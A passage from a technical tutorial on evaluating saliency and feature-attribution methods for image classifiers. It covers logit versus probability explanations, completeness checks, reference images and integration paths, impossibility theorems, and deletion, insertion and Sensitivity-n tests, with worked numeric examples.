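The first inequality means that the feature raises the class's logit. The second means that it raises the rivals' logits more, when the changes are exponentiated and averaged with the weights $\alpha_k$. The proof, in the extended version of the paper (2025), takes these weights from the probabilities without the feature and assumes that the feature can be completely absent. In the example, both rivals have a weight of ½, so the right-hand side is (7.389 + 1)/2 = 4.19. Since 2.718 lies between 1 and 4.19, the theorem applies.

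The feature raises the logits of the two rival classes by an average of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, the same as its effect on class 1, so the probability gradient at (0, 0, 0) is zero. The probability of class 1 still falls because softmax exponentiates the logits, and raising one rival logit by 2 and the other by 0 increases the sum of their exponentials more than raising both by 1. If the feature had raised the logit of class 2 by less than about 1.49, the probability of class 1 would have risen.

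A faithful explainer can therefore assign negative contributions to parts of the object itself. If the animal's wings match another species better, a faithful map for the probability of the correct species gives the wings a negative value. Cai and colleagues use the theorem to explain why some tests that remove pixels and retrain the network underrate good explainers.

### Contrasting a class with its rivals

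Some methods make the comparison with the rivals explicit. In 2019, *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* extended LRP by subtracting the relevance of the other classes, in proportions taken from the softmax gradient. Wang and Wang proposed a more general version in 2022. It computes a logit map $\phi^k$ for each class and combines them:

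$$\phi^c_{\text{contrast}} = \phi^c - \sum_{k\neq c}\alpha_k\phi^k$$

When the maps are gradients, this is the bracketed expression in the second gradient formula. With most gradient-based methods, a tester can therefore get the same map, up to a constant factor, by explaining the probability.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with their own code. In one experiment, they changed the pixels of ImageNet images very slightly in the direction of each map and measured how the outputs of nine networks changed. Logit maps mainly raised the logit, and did so more than contrastive maps, which were better at raising the probability and also raised the accuracy.

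In another experiment, they used a VGG-16 that classifies 200 species of birds. They computed Grad-CAM maps without the step that removes negative values, then kept only the positive or only the negative regions of each image and blurred the rest. They recorded the explained class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. With a good map, this share should be high when the positive regions are kept and low when the negative regions are kept.

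| Class explained | Whole image | Positive regions: logit / contrastive | Negative regions: logit / contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, runner-up above 0.1 | 0.712 | 0.747 / 0.858 | 0.428 / 0.271 |
| Runner-up, itself above 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.461 / 0.759 | 0.402 / 0.199 |
| Top class, runner-up below 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.981 / 0.979 | 0.442 / 0.351 |

The contrastive maps did much better when the runner-up class also had a substantial probability. When one class dominated, the positive regions of the two maps were equally good, and only the negative regions differed. Eriksson and colleagues reasonably object that the original paper evaluates every method by the probability, which favours the method that explains the probability. They see the maps themselves as the paper's greatest contribution, because the logit maps for the top two species differed mostly in intensity, while the contrastive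 maps were almost complementary. In the examples they show, subtracting the unweighted mean of the other classes' maps barely changed the original map, which suggests that this network's logits had little common shift.

*CASE* (2025) checks how similar logit maps are by measuring how far an explainer's maps for the top two classes overlap, which any tester can do. On a VGG network, the overlap was typically above 50% for most of the methods the paper examined. A high overlap does not prove that the explainer ignores the class, since two species of bird share most of their evidence, but it is more suspicious when the classes are a dog and a ball.

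Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, blame the use of logits for maps that highlight too much, and propose applying a softmax to the maps themselves. Their project page, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, gives the steps. The program computes a map $A_k$ for each of $K$ classes. At every pixel it then applies the softmax across the classes:

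$$M_c = \frac{e^{A_c}}{\sum_k e^{A_k}}$$

Finally, it multiplies $A_c$ by $M_c$ wherever $M_c$ exceeds $1/K$ by more than 0.005, and sets the other pixels to zero.

This raised the share of attribution in the correct cell by 0.24 on average for a ResNet-50 on 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs. Scores improved by up to a factor of two across 18 explainers and seven network designs. The gain may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because a grid of different classes suits a method that suppresses what the classes have in common.

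The result also depends on the scale of the maps. The example code on the project page multiplies them by 10 before the softmax, a factor missing from the formula. Suppose a pixel has contributions of 0.5 for "boat", 0.6 for "train" and 0 for "horse". The formula gives an $M$ of 0.37 for "boat", which is above the threshold of 0.338, so the pixel stays in the map. With the factor of 10, $M$ is 0.27 and the pixel is removed. After this reweighting, the contributions no longer add up to a change in the logit or the probability, even if the original ones did.

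ContrastiveCAMs, which Setpal and Liu (2026) propose in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, keep an exact link to the prediction. They start from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each feature map by its gradient cell by cell instead of averaging the gradient first. If the network ends in a linear layer without a constant term, the cells of the HiResCAM map $\mathcal{A}_k$ sum to the logit $z_k$. Setpal and Liu prove that adding any pattern whatever to the maps of all classes leaves the prediction the same, so a single map can highlight an arbitrary region. They therefore take the difference between two classes' maps, $\mathcal{C}_{c,k} = \mathcal{A}_c - \mathcal{A}_k$, in which the added pattern cancels. The cells of each difference sum to $z_c - z_k$, and together the differences determine the probability:

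$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-(z_c - z_k)}}$$

For "boat" the differences are 0, 2 and 3, which give 1/(1 + 0.135 + 0.050) = 0.84, the same probability as before.

A full explanation needs one map for each rival class, or 999 maps for an ImageNet classifier. Setpal and Liu also define a single map that subtracts the average over all classes. This removes the shift but gives an implausible class as much weight as a close rival. They developed the maps to train networks that rely less on backgrounds. The guarantee covers cells of the last feature map, and because each cell draws on a larger area of the image, the guarantee doesn't apply exactly to pixels.

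### The case for logits

A logit is still the right output for some questions. Someone who wants to know which parts of an image count as evidence of a dog may not want a cat elsewhere in the image to count as evidence against the dog. Logit attributions also don't shrink as the predicted probability approaches 1, and adding another breed to the list of classes doesn't by itself change them.

The better output also depends on the explainer, though advice on this conflicts. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, and recommend them for Integrated Gradients in particular, but say that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because of the vanishing gradients. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Their benchmark, BackX, uses networks trained to respond to a trigger pattern, so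 they knew which pixels should score highly. Across nine explainers tested on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs, Grad-CAM and its relative FullGrad tended to do better with probabilities, and Integrated Gradients and its relatives with logits. For methods that use the gradient at the image, the better choice varied, although explaining logits located the trigger more accurately.

BackX provides stronger evidence than Lerma and Lucas, who argue mainly from the formulas, but the formulas can also explain the BackX results. In Grad-CAM, the factor that makes the gradient vanish is the same across the image, so it changes only the scale of the map, and explaining the probability adds a contrast with competing classes. In Integrated Gradients, the factor changes along the path, and the part where the probability rises fastest contributes most to the total. The images in that part may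 be dim and unlike the one the tester wants explained.

The choice of output mattered less on the datasets with more classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, but those datasets also had different images. They also found that the explainers performed consistently whether scored by changes in the logits or in the probabilities. However, a trigger that overrides everything else leaves little competition between classes, and the bird experiment shows that the choice of output matters most when two classes are close.

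### Temperature and calibration

Dividing all logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax changes the probabilities but not their order. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the predicted class is "boat" at any temperature:

| Temperature | Boat | Train | Horse | Train's share of the rivals' probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.73 |
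| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.62 |

The gradients of the logits all scale by the same factor, so their map looks the same. The probability map can change in more than scale, because the last column is the weight $\alpha_k$ with which the evidence for "train" counts against "boat". Some explainers include the temperature in their method. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, 2024) makes it a trainable parameter, and the method's region values add up to the predicted probability.

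Engineers often adjust the temperature to calibrate a classifier, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. An attribution can be faithful even if the probability is poorly calibrated. If a network gives "boat" a probability of 0.98 but is right in only 70% of such cases, a faithful map still shows how the pixels produced the 0.98, but it isn't evidence that the 0.98 is reliable. If the system in use applies a temperature, the explainer has to include that temperature when explaining the probability.

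### One output throughout

Software does not always show which output it explains. Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM with logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities. LIME usually explains the probability, so a LIME explanation and a standard Grad-CAM map usually differ in the output they explain as well as in method.

A correct explainer can fail a test that measures a different output from the one it explains. In the three-class example, an explainer of the logit correctly gives the feature +1 for class 1. Removing the feature raises the class 1 probability from 0.245 to 0.333, so a test based on probability would count the +1 as an error. The tester should state which output the attributions explain, including the class, any rival classes and the temperature, and use that same output in the explainer and in every check.

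## Checking that contributions add up to the output

The contributions of all the pixels should together account for the output they explain. If $f$ is the chosen output, $x$ the image and $x'$ the reference image, completeness requires

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

When an explainer uses many reference images, the classifier's average output on them replaces $f(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check and consider it most desirable when people use the score as a number, for example to estimate an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top class. Sarpong and Commey note that completeness is a theorem about a method, not a hypothesis about a dataset, so checking it tests the computation. If Integrated Gradients fails the check on an image, the program has an error or the approximation is too coarse.

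### Why Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add up

Let $h(t) = f(x' + t(x - x'))$ be the output a fraction $t$ of the way from the reference image to the input. By the chain rule,

$$h'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,g_i(t)$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the derivative with respect to pixel $i$ at that point. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the Integrated Gradients contributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives $h(1) - h(0) = f(x) - f(x')$. The output has to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of networks built from the usual layers. The same argument works for a curved path.

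For Shapley values, start from the reference image and switch the features to their values in the input one at a time. Let $v_k$ be the output after $k$ switches. The changes form a telescoping sum, in which all the intermediate outputs cancel:

$$(v_1 - v_0) + (v_2 - v_1) + \dots + (v_d - v_{d-1}) = v_d - v_0 = f(x) - f(x')$$

Every order of switching gives this total, so the average over all orders does too. An estimate based on only a few complete orders also adds up exactly, however inaccurate its individual values are. Kernel SHAP's values add up because its regression includes the total as a constraint. In both cases, the check can't detect that the explainer used too few samples.

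### Explainers without a fixed total

Many explainers make no such promise. The two-pixel network, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), shows how far their totals can be from the change in output:

| Explainer | Total the values should reach | Total in the two-pixel network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | $f(x) - f(x')$ | 1 |
| SHAP | $f(x)$ minus the average output for the reference images | 1 |
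| LRP, original rules | $f(x)$, minus whatever goes to the network's constant terms | 0 |
| LIME | none | 1 with equal weights |
| Gradient saliency | none | 0 |
| Occlusion | none | 0 |
| RISE | none | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | none | not applicable |

Grad-CAM averages gradients over each feature map and discards negative values, so the sum of its map need not equal the logit. For explainers like Grad-CAM, a difference between the two does not indicate a programming error, and a tester can skip this check.

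For LIME, the useful number is how well its linear model reproduces the classifier's outputs for the altered copies. With $g(z)$ as the linear model's prediction for copy $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ as the weight of that copy and $\bar f$ as the weighted average output, the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - \bar f)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit. In the two-pixel network, the four possible copies have outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If the copies are weighted equally and the linear model includes a constant term, LIME gives each pixel a contribution of ½ and predicts ¼, ¾, ¾ and 1¼. The contributions sum to 1, which equals the change in output, but the linear model is wrong by ¼ on every copy and $R^2$ is only 0.67.

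The tester should measure the fit on copies that LIME did not use to choose its weights, because a model with 100 superpixels can fit 100 copies almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly. The tester also needs to state whether LIME fitted logits or probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that a linear model can predict any real number, which suits logits better than probabilities.

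### Measuring the gap

The tester runs the classifier on the input and on the reference image and records the same output for both. The next step is to add up all the signed contributions, including every colour channel, before any software takes absolute values, removes negative ones or rescales the map for display. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The gap is

$$\delta = \sum_i \phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)$$

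Suppose the logit for "boat" is 4.0 for the photograph and 0.5 for the reference image, a change of 3.5, and the contributions sum to 3.4. The gap is 3.4 − 3.5 = −0.1, or about 3% of the change. This percentage becomes meaningless when the two outputs are nearly equal, so the results should also include the absolute gap. Gaps of opposite sign cancel in an average over images, so the median and maximum absolute gaps are more informative.

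*Integrated Gradients* in Captum, a library of explainers for PyTorch, returns the gap between the sum of the contributions and the change in output for each image if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`. By default, the function approximates the integral with 50 steps and uses zeros as the reference image. These zeros often correspond to grey rather than black, because many classifiers first subtract the average colour of the training images. A tester who then checks Captum's result by running the classifier on a black image will find a gap even if the contributions add up correctly for the grey reference. Setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` omits the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so the values no longer add up to the change in output.

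The SHAP library includes a similar check in DeepExplainer, its implementation of DeepSHAP. The option `check_additivity`, on by default, compares the sum of the contributions with the classifier's output minus its average output for the reference images. Turning the option off removes the error message but doesn't correct the map. The check uses the same reference images to calculate both values, so it can't detect when there are too few of them. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000.

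### Common causes of a gap

If Integrated Gradients contributions don't add up correctly, the first thing to try is more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging the derivatives at $m$ evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input itself. In the two-pixel network, the derivative drops from 1 to 0 halfway along the path, and the contributions sum to 0.80 with 5 steps, 0.96 with 25 and 0.99 with 101. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. If the gap stays the same as the number of steps grows, something other than the number of steps is causing it.

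The two sides of the comparison may use different outputs, such as a logit and a probability. If the logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 1 for the image and all 0 for the reference, the logit for the first class, "boat", changes by 4 but its probability changes by only 0.51. With several reference images, a similar mistake is to use the output for their average image instead of the average of their outputs. Leaving the network in training mode also causes gaps, because dropout switches off random neurons during training and so makes the output vary from run to run.

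DeepLIFT and LRP, which pass the output back layer by layer, need a rule for every kind of layer. If the software has no rule for a layer, it may use the ordinary gradient there without warning. Using more steps cannot fix this, because these methods do not integrate along a path.

### Conservation in vision transformers

Missing rules are a particular problem for vision transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to windows. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of LRP for such networks. LRP's form of completeness is conservation, which means that the relevance (LRP's term for contributions) in each layer should sum to the logit itself, without subtracting the output for a reference image.

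AttnLRP, an earlier extension of LRP, has rules for the attention blocks of ordinary transformers but not for patch merging and similar operations. Using gradients in their place can destroy the total because of the normalisation layers. Normalisation gives the same output $g$ if all its inputs $a_i$ are multiplied by the same positive number $s$, so $g(sa) = g(a)$. Differentiating with respect to $s$ at $s = 1$ gives

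$$\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i} = 0$$

The gradient rule assigns relevance values that cancel exactly in this sum. HiLRP avoids this by treating the divisor in the normalisation as a constant. Its program also stops if any normalisation layer runs without this constant-divisor rule.

The group tested conservation on 100 images by dividing the summed relevance at the pixels by the logit, so that 1 is exact. They also computed the pointing game score:

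| Network | AttnLRP without the missing rules: pointing game / conservation | HiLRP: pointing game / conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 / 3.08 | 0.96 / 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.16 |

AttnLRP's maps correctly localised the object in 80 to 98% of the images even though their totals were either zero or three times too large, so a localisation test alone would have missed the fault. The group also compared two rules for the attention weights. On a standard transformer, the rule with the larger conservation error localised better.

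HiLRP's pixel contributions do not add up to the logit. On EfficientViT-B1, they total only 13% of it, though this is clearly an improvement on a total of zero. Nishankar and colleagues prove conservation for the operations inside the network and confirm it to machine precision in a reference implementation. They attribute the loss at the pixels to a rule that favours positive weights, which they apply to the first layers to reduce noise.

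### Many maps with the same total

Completeness is a single equation, so for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, it leaves 50,175 of the 50,176 contributions free. Multiplying a map by the right number makes it pass, unless the map sums to zero. If a map of random numbers sums to 20 and the output changed by 3.5, multiplying every value by 0.175 makes the map complete. The same kind of rescaling would make a Grad-CAM map pass.

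Sound methods can disagree as well. For $f = x_1x_2$, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), both pixels equal $t$ on the straight path. The derivative with respect to each is therefore $t$, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives each pixel ½. If $x_1$ changes first instead, it receives 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, and $x_2$ then receives the whole change in $f$.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ | Total |
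|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two pixels play identical roles here, which is a good reason to prefer equal shares. Symmetry doesn't always determine the shares, though. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is smaller along the whole path, while Shapley values give each input ½. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

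Adding more axioms narrows the options. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, combine completeness with linearity and a form of sensitivity. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions, and sensitivity means that a feature the model ignores gets zero. For a linear model, these axioms fix every contribution as the feature's coefficient times $x_i - x'_i$. For a smooth nonlinear model, the contributions can differ from a formula of this kind by at most

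$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ measures how strongly the model curves, and $L$ limits how fast the attributions change when the model changes. The bound grows with the number of pixels, so it says little about a large photograph unless the network is nearly linear.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive and keep only linearity. One of their alternatives scores a feature by the average output over all values of the other features. In the two-pixel network with inputs between 0 and 1, each pixel scores 1 because either one is enough to produce the full output. The scores total 2, so they fail the completeness check, but they are a reasonable measure of something other than each pixel's share of the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* also says that none of these axioms is absolutely necessary. It observes that papers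 based on axioms usually conclude that only their own method satisfies them, but that these papers start from different axioms.

### The reference image and the path

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate the effects of the two choices behind any path-based map. They write the path as a straight line plus a deviation $\xi(t)$ that is zero at both ends:

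$$\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x') + \xi(t)$$

The contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which depends on the reference image $x'$ but not on the path, so a different path only moves credit between pixels. In the product example, changing $x_1$ first moves ½ from $x_1$ to $x_2$. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, every path gives the same contributions.

Some recent explainers change both the starting image and the path. They use an image generator to find a noise image that corresponds to the input, then follow the generator's curved path from the noise to the input. To find out which change helps, the two researchers tested 15 attribution methods with nine metrics on three datasets (ImageNet, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Flowers-102) and two networks (a ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2). They explained the logit of the correct class for 1,000 to 1,480 correctly classified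 images per dataset.

Across 96 comparisons with two generators, a straight line between the same endpoints did significantly better than the curved path in 43 and significantly worse in 16. Most of the straight line's wins came from one generator; with the other, the curved path won slightly more often. Giving each image a noise reference that belonged to another image improved the scores in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in seven, so matching the reference to the image seems unnecessary.

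The best method needed no generator. It draws reference images whose pixels are independent Gaussian noise, limited to the valid range, and averages Integrated Gradients over them. With 16 references it ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two:

| Average score | Black reference | One Gaussian reference | 16 Gaussian references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.127 | 0.090 |
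| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.277 | 0.347 | 0.458 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.709 | 0.806 | 0.851 |
| Similarity of maps for different classes (lower is better) | 0.612 | 0.527 | 0.400 |

Deletion tracks the class probability as the highest-scoring pixels are removed from the image, and insertion tracks it as they are added back. The methods in all three columns satisfy completeness, so completeness could not have predicted these differences.

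Part of the advantage comes from extra computation, since 16 references with 100 steps each require 16 times as many gradients as one. But averaging 16 paths from a single Gaussian reference takes as much computation, and the 16 references did better in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in one. The ranking leaves out three methods that ran only on the ResNet-50. The deletion and insertion tests replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is closer to the average of the Gaussian references than to black and may have favoured the Gaussian references.

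A completeness check can catch the problem that Kavak and Wachinger report in DDPath, an explainer based on a diffusion model. They say its published algorithm averages the gradients along its path without multiplying them by the change in each pixel. Its values therefore don't add up to the change in output, and they behave like a smoothed version of gradient saliency.

### The limits of complete and linear methods

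Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, we can't safely infer from a positive contribution that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a zero contribution that the feature doesn't matter. Both inferences are common. The paper calls a method linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

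A pixel's contribution can satisfy completeness without showing whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the output. Suppose an image has one pixel, with brightness 0.8, and the reference is black. Two models both output 2 at 0.8 and 1 at 0. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the first model's output rises from 1.9 to 2.1, while the second's falls from 2.1 to 1.9. Completeness gives the pixel a contribution of 2 − 1 = 1 in both models, because it compares the output at 0.8 with the output at the reference, which is far from 0.8.

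The theorem assumes first that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question. It assumes second that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can do this if they are large enough.

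Now take any rule that uses the attributions alone to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let $a$ be the rule's probability of being right for the least favourable model with the first behaviour, and $b$ the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$a + b \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves ½ for each. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model must be wrong at least 90% of the time for some falling ones, or come arbitrarily close to that. The theorem shows that methods can satisfy completeness and linearity without their values guaranteeing correct conclusions about small changes. It doesn't show that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it.

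The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so attributions could still be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten convolutional networks for each of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change in output, or the output's sensitivity to the pixel. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, but so did gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME, so the image experiments don't show that completeness caused the poor results. On some tabular datasets, the simpler methods did much better than guessing.

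Despite the theorem, the usual attribution methods recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient also reliably distinguishes features that affect the output from those that don't. For larger changes, a tester can alter the image and run the classifier again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they erased the watermark from a horse picture. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed for a watermark of ten pixels, assuming that the output can't change faster than the pixels do. With about 20,000 runs, a tester would detect a change in output of more than 1% with a probability above 90% and get no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

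## Checking that removing pixels changes the output as predicted

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. To check how an explainer has divided that sum among the parts of an image, a tester can remove some of the parts, run the classifier again and compare the change in output with the attributions. Ranking tests use only the order of the attributions. They remove parts from the highest attribution to the lowest and measure how quickly the output falls. Magnitude tests also use the size of each attribution, so they can check whether removing a part with an attribution of 0.4 lowers the output by about 0.4.

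### Deletion and insertion curves

The basic ranking test, known as pixel flipping, has four steps:

1. Sort the features (pixels, tiles or superpixels) by their attributions for the chosen class.
2. Replace the highest-scoring feature with a fill value and record the classifier's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the output against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

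This plot is the deletion curve. If the highest-scoring features affect the output most, the output falls early, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the features from the highest-scoring down, so a large area is good. *RISE* introduced both measures, using the class probability as the output. It sets deleted pixels to a constant value but starts insertion from a blurred copy of the image.

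If $x_k$ is the image after step $k$ of $K$, the area is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x_{k-1})+f(x_k)}{2}$$

Some authors instead average the outputs after each step, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_k)$, which leaves out the intact image. For a deletion curve, this makes the area smaller by $\frac{f(x_0)-f(x_K)}{2K}$. If the probability falls by 0.8 in total, the difference is 0.1 with four steps but only 0.004 with 100, so areas computed with few steps are comparable only if they use the same formula.

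The size of the steps also matters. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) removes 1% of the pixels at a time from 224 by 224 photographs, or about 502 pixels per step. For much larger images, it uses steps that start very small and grow, because the relevant evidence can occupy less than 0.01% of the image and would be removed in the first 1% step. Shuffling pixels with tied scores prevents their position in the image from determining the order of removal. Grad-CAM, for example, sets whole regions to exactly zero, and a program that breaks ties by pixel position will remove those regions from top to bottom.

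### An example with four superpixels

Suppose a photograph of a boat has four superpixels, and an explainer gives the hull 0.5, the sail 0.2, the water 0.1 and the sky 0.0. The probability of "boat" is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for the reference image, so the attributions correctly add up to 0.8. The tester removes the superpixels in both orders:

| Number removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
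|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first (hull, sail, water, sky) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.3625 |
| Lowest first (sky, water, sail, hull) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.675 |

The first area is (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05)/4 = 0.3625, where the first and last outputs are given half weight. Restoring only the hull produces the same image as removing the sky, water and sail, so the insertion curve is the second row read backwards (0.10, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 0.90) and its area is also 0.675. This holds only when both tests use the same fill, and *RISE* uses a different fill for each.

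A small area under the deletion curve may mean that the removed tiles contained the evidence, or only that removing them disrupted the network. Also testing the reverse order, with the lowest-ranked tiles removed first, helps guard against this ambiguity. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores explainers by the area between the two curves, after rescaling the probabilities so that 1 is the average for intact images and 0 is the average for fully degraded ones. Rescaling our example in the same way gives a score of (0.675 − 0.3625)/0.8 = 0.39. A random order scores 0 on average, because its reverse is also a random order.

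On a ResNet-50 with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, Grad-CAM scored 0.536 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.401. Saliency maps, which use the absolute value of the gradient, scored 0.287, while the signed gradient scored 0.002, no better than a random order. Schulz and colleagues' proposed explainer scored 0.573, but they had chosen its settings using this same score, which gave it an advantage over the methods they ran with standard settings.

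Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas. They can do this because both areas depend only on the order of the attributions, and they use a smooth approximation of that order during training. Since the explainer is trained to achieve good areas, stronger evidence for it has to come from another test. Attributions of 100, 3, 2 and 1 for the hull, sail, water and sky would also get exactly the same areas as 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, because the order is the same.

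*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the coarseness of one explainer's maps on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. It attributes the insertion result to spread-out maps restoring secondary evidence early, which helps when the image starts out blank. The paper prefers deletion because the early deletion steps test images close to the one being explained.

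### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that also uses the sizes of the attributions. An explainer satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the attributions in the set add up to the drop in output when the tester removes the set:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

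Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without the features in $S$. When $n$ is the number of all features, this is completeness. When $n$ is 1, each attribution has to equal the drop from removing that feature alone. For the boat, the single removals give:

| Superpixel | Attribution | Probability without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sail | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Water | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
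| Sky | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The drops in the output don't equal the attributions, and the explainer ranks the sail above the water even though removing the water alone lowers the output more. Still, the Pearson correlation between attributions and drops is about 0.95.

The mismatch does not necessarily mean the explainer is flawed, because the superpixels interact. Removing the sail from the intact photograph lowers the output by 0.10, but removing it after the hull lowers the output by 0.20, since the classifier then has less other evidence of a boat. Removing the sky has no effect if it goes first and lowers the output by 0.05 if it goes last. Each attribution must summarise several such effects in one number. The four single drops add up to only 0.65, whereas removing everything lowers the output by 0.80, so no attributions for this image can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and completeness.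 Four superpixels form 15 non-empty sets, so Sensitivity-n for all $n$ would require four numbers to satisfy 15 equations.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of LRP, pixel value times gradient, and occlusion of single pixels) satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. They therefore measured how closely the summed attributions correlate with the drops in output. For each image and each $n$, from one feature up to about 80% of them, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features, set the features in each set to zero, and computed the correlation across the sets. They then averaged the correlations over 1,000 images per dataset.

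The original study used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and film reviews. Occlusion did best for very small sets of features, as expected, because it satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. Its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, and the researchers recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing how many features act together. They saw the same pattern when they removed pixels from a handwritten zero in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but Integrated Gradients' ranking changed it faster after about 20 pixels. On a very shallow, nearly linear text classifier, all the methods gave the same results and correlated almost perfectly with the drops in output.

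The test was less informative on photographs. When Schulz and colleagues removed random single pixels from ImageNet images, all the explainers scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, with little difference between them. When they removed tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, the scores extended to about 0.3 and the differences became visible. A likely reason, given by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is that removing scattered pixels loses very little information, because the neighbouring pixels show almost the same thing. Large random sets of single pixels also resemble one another, since each takes a similar share from every part of the photograph, so there is little variation to correlate.

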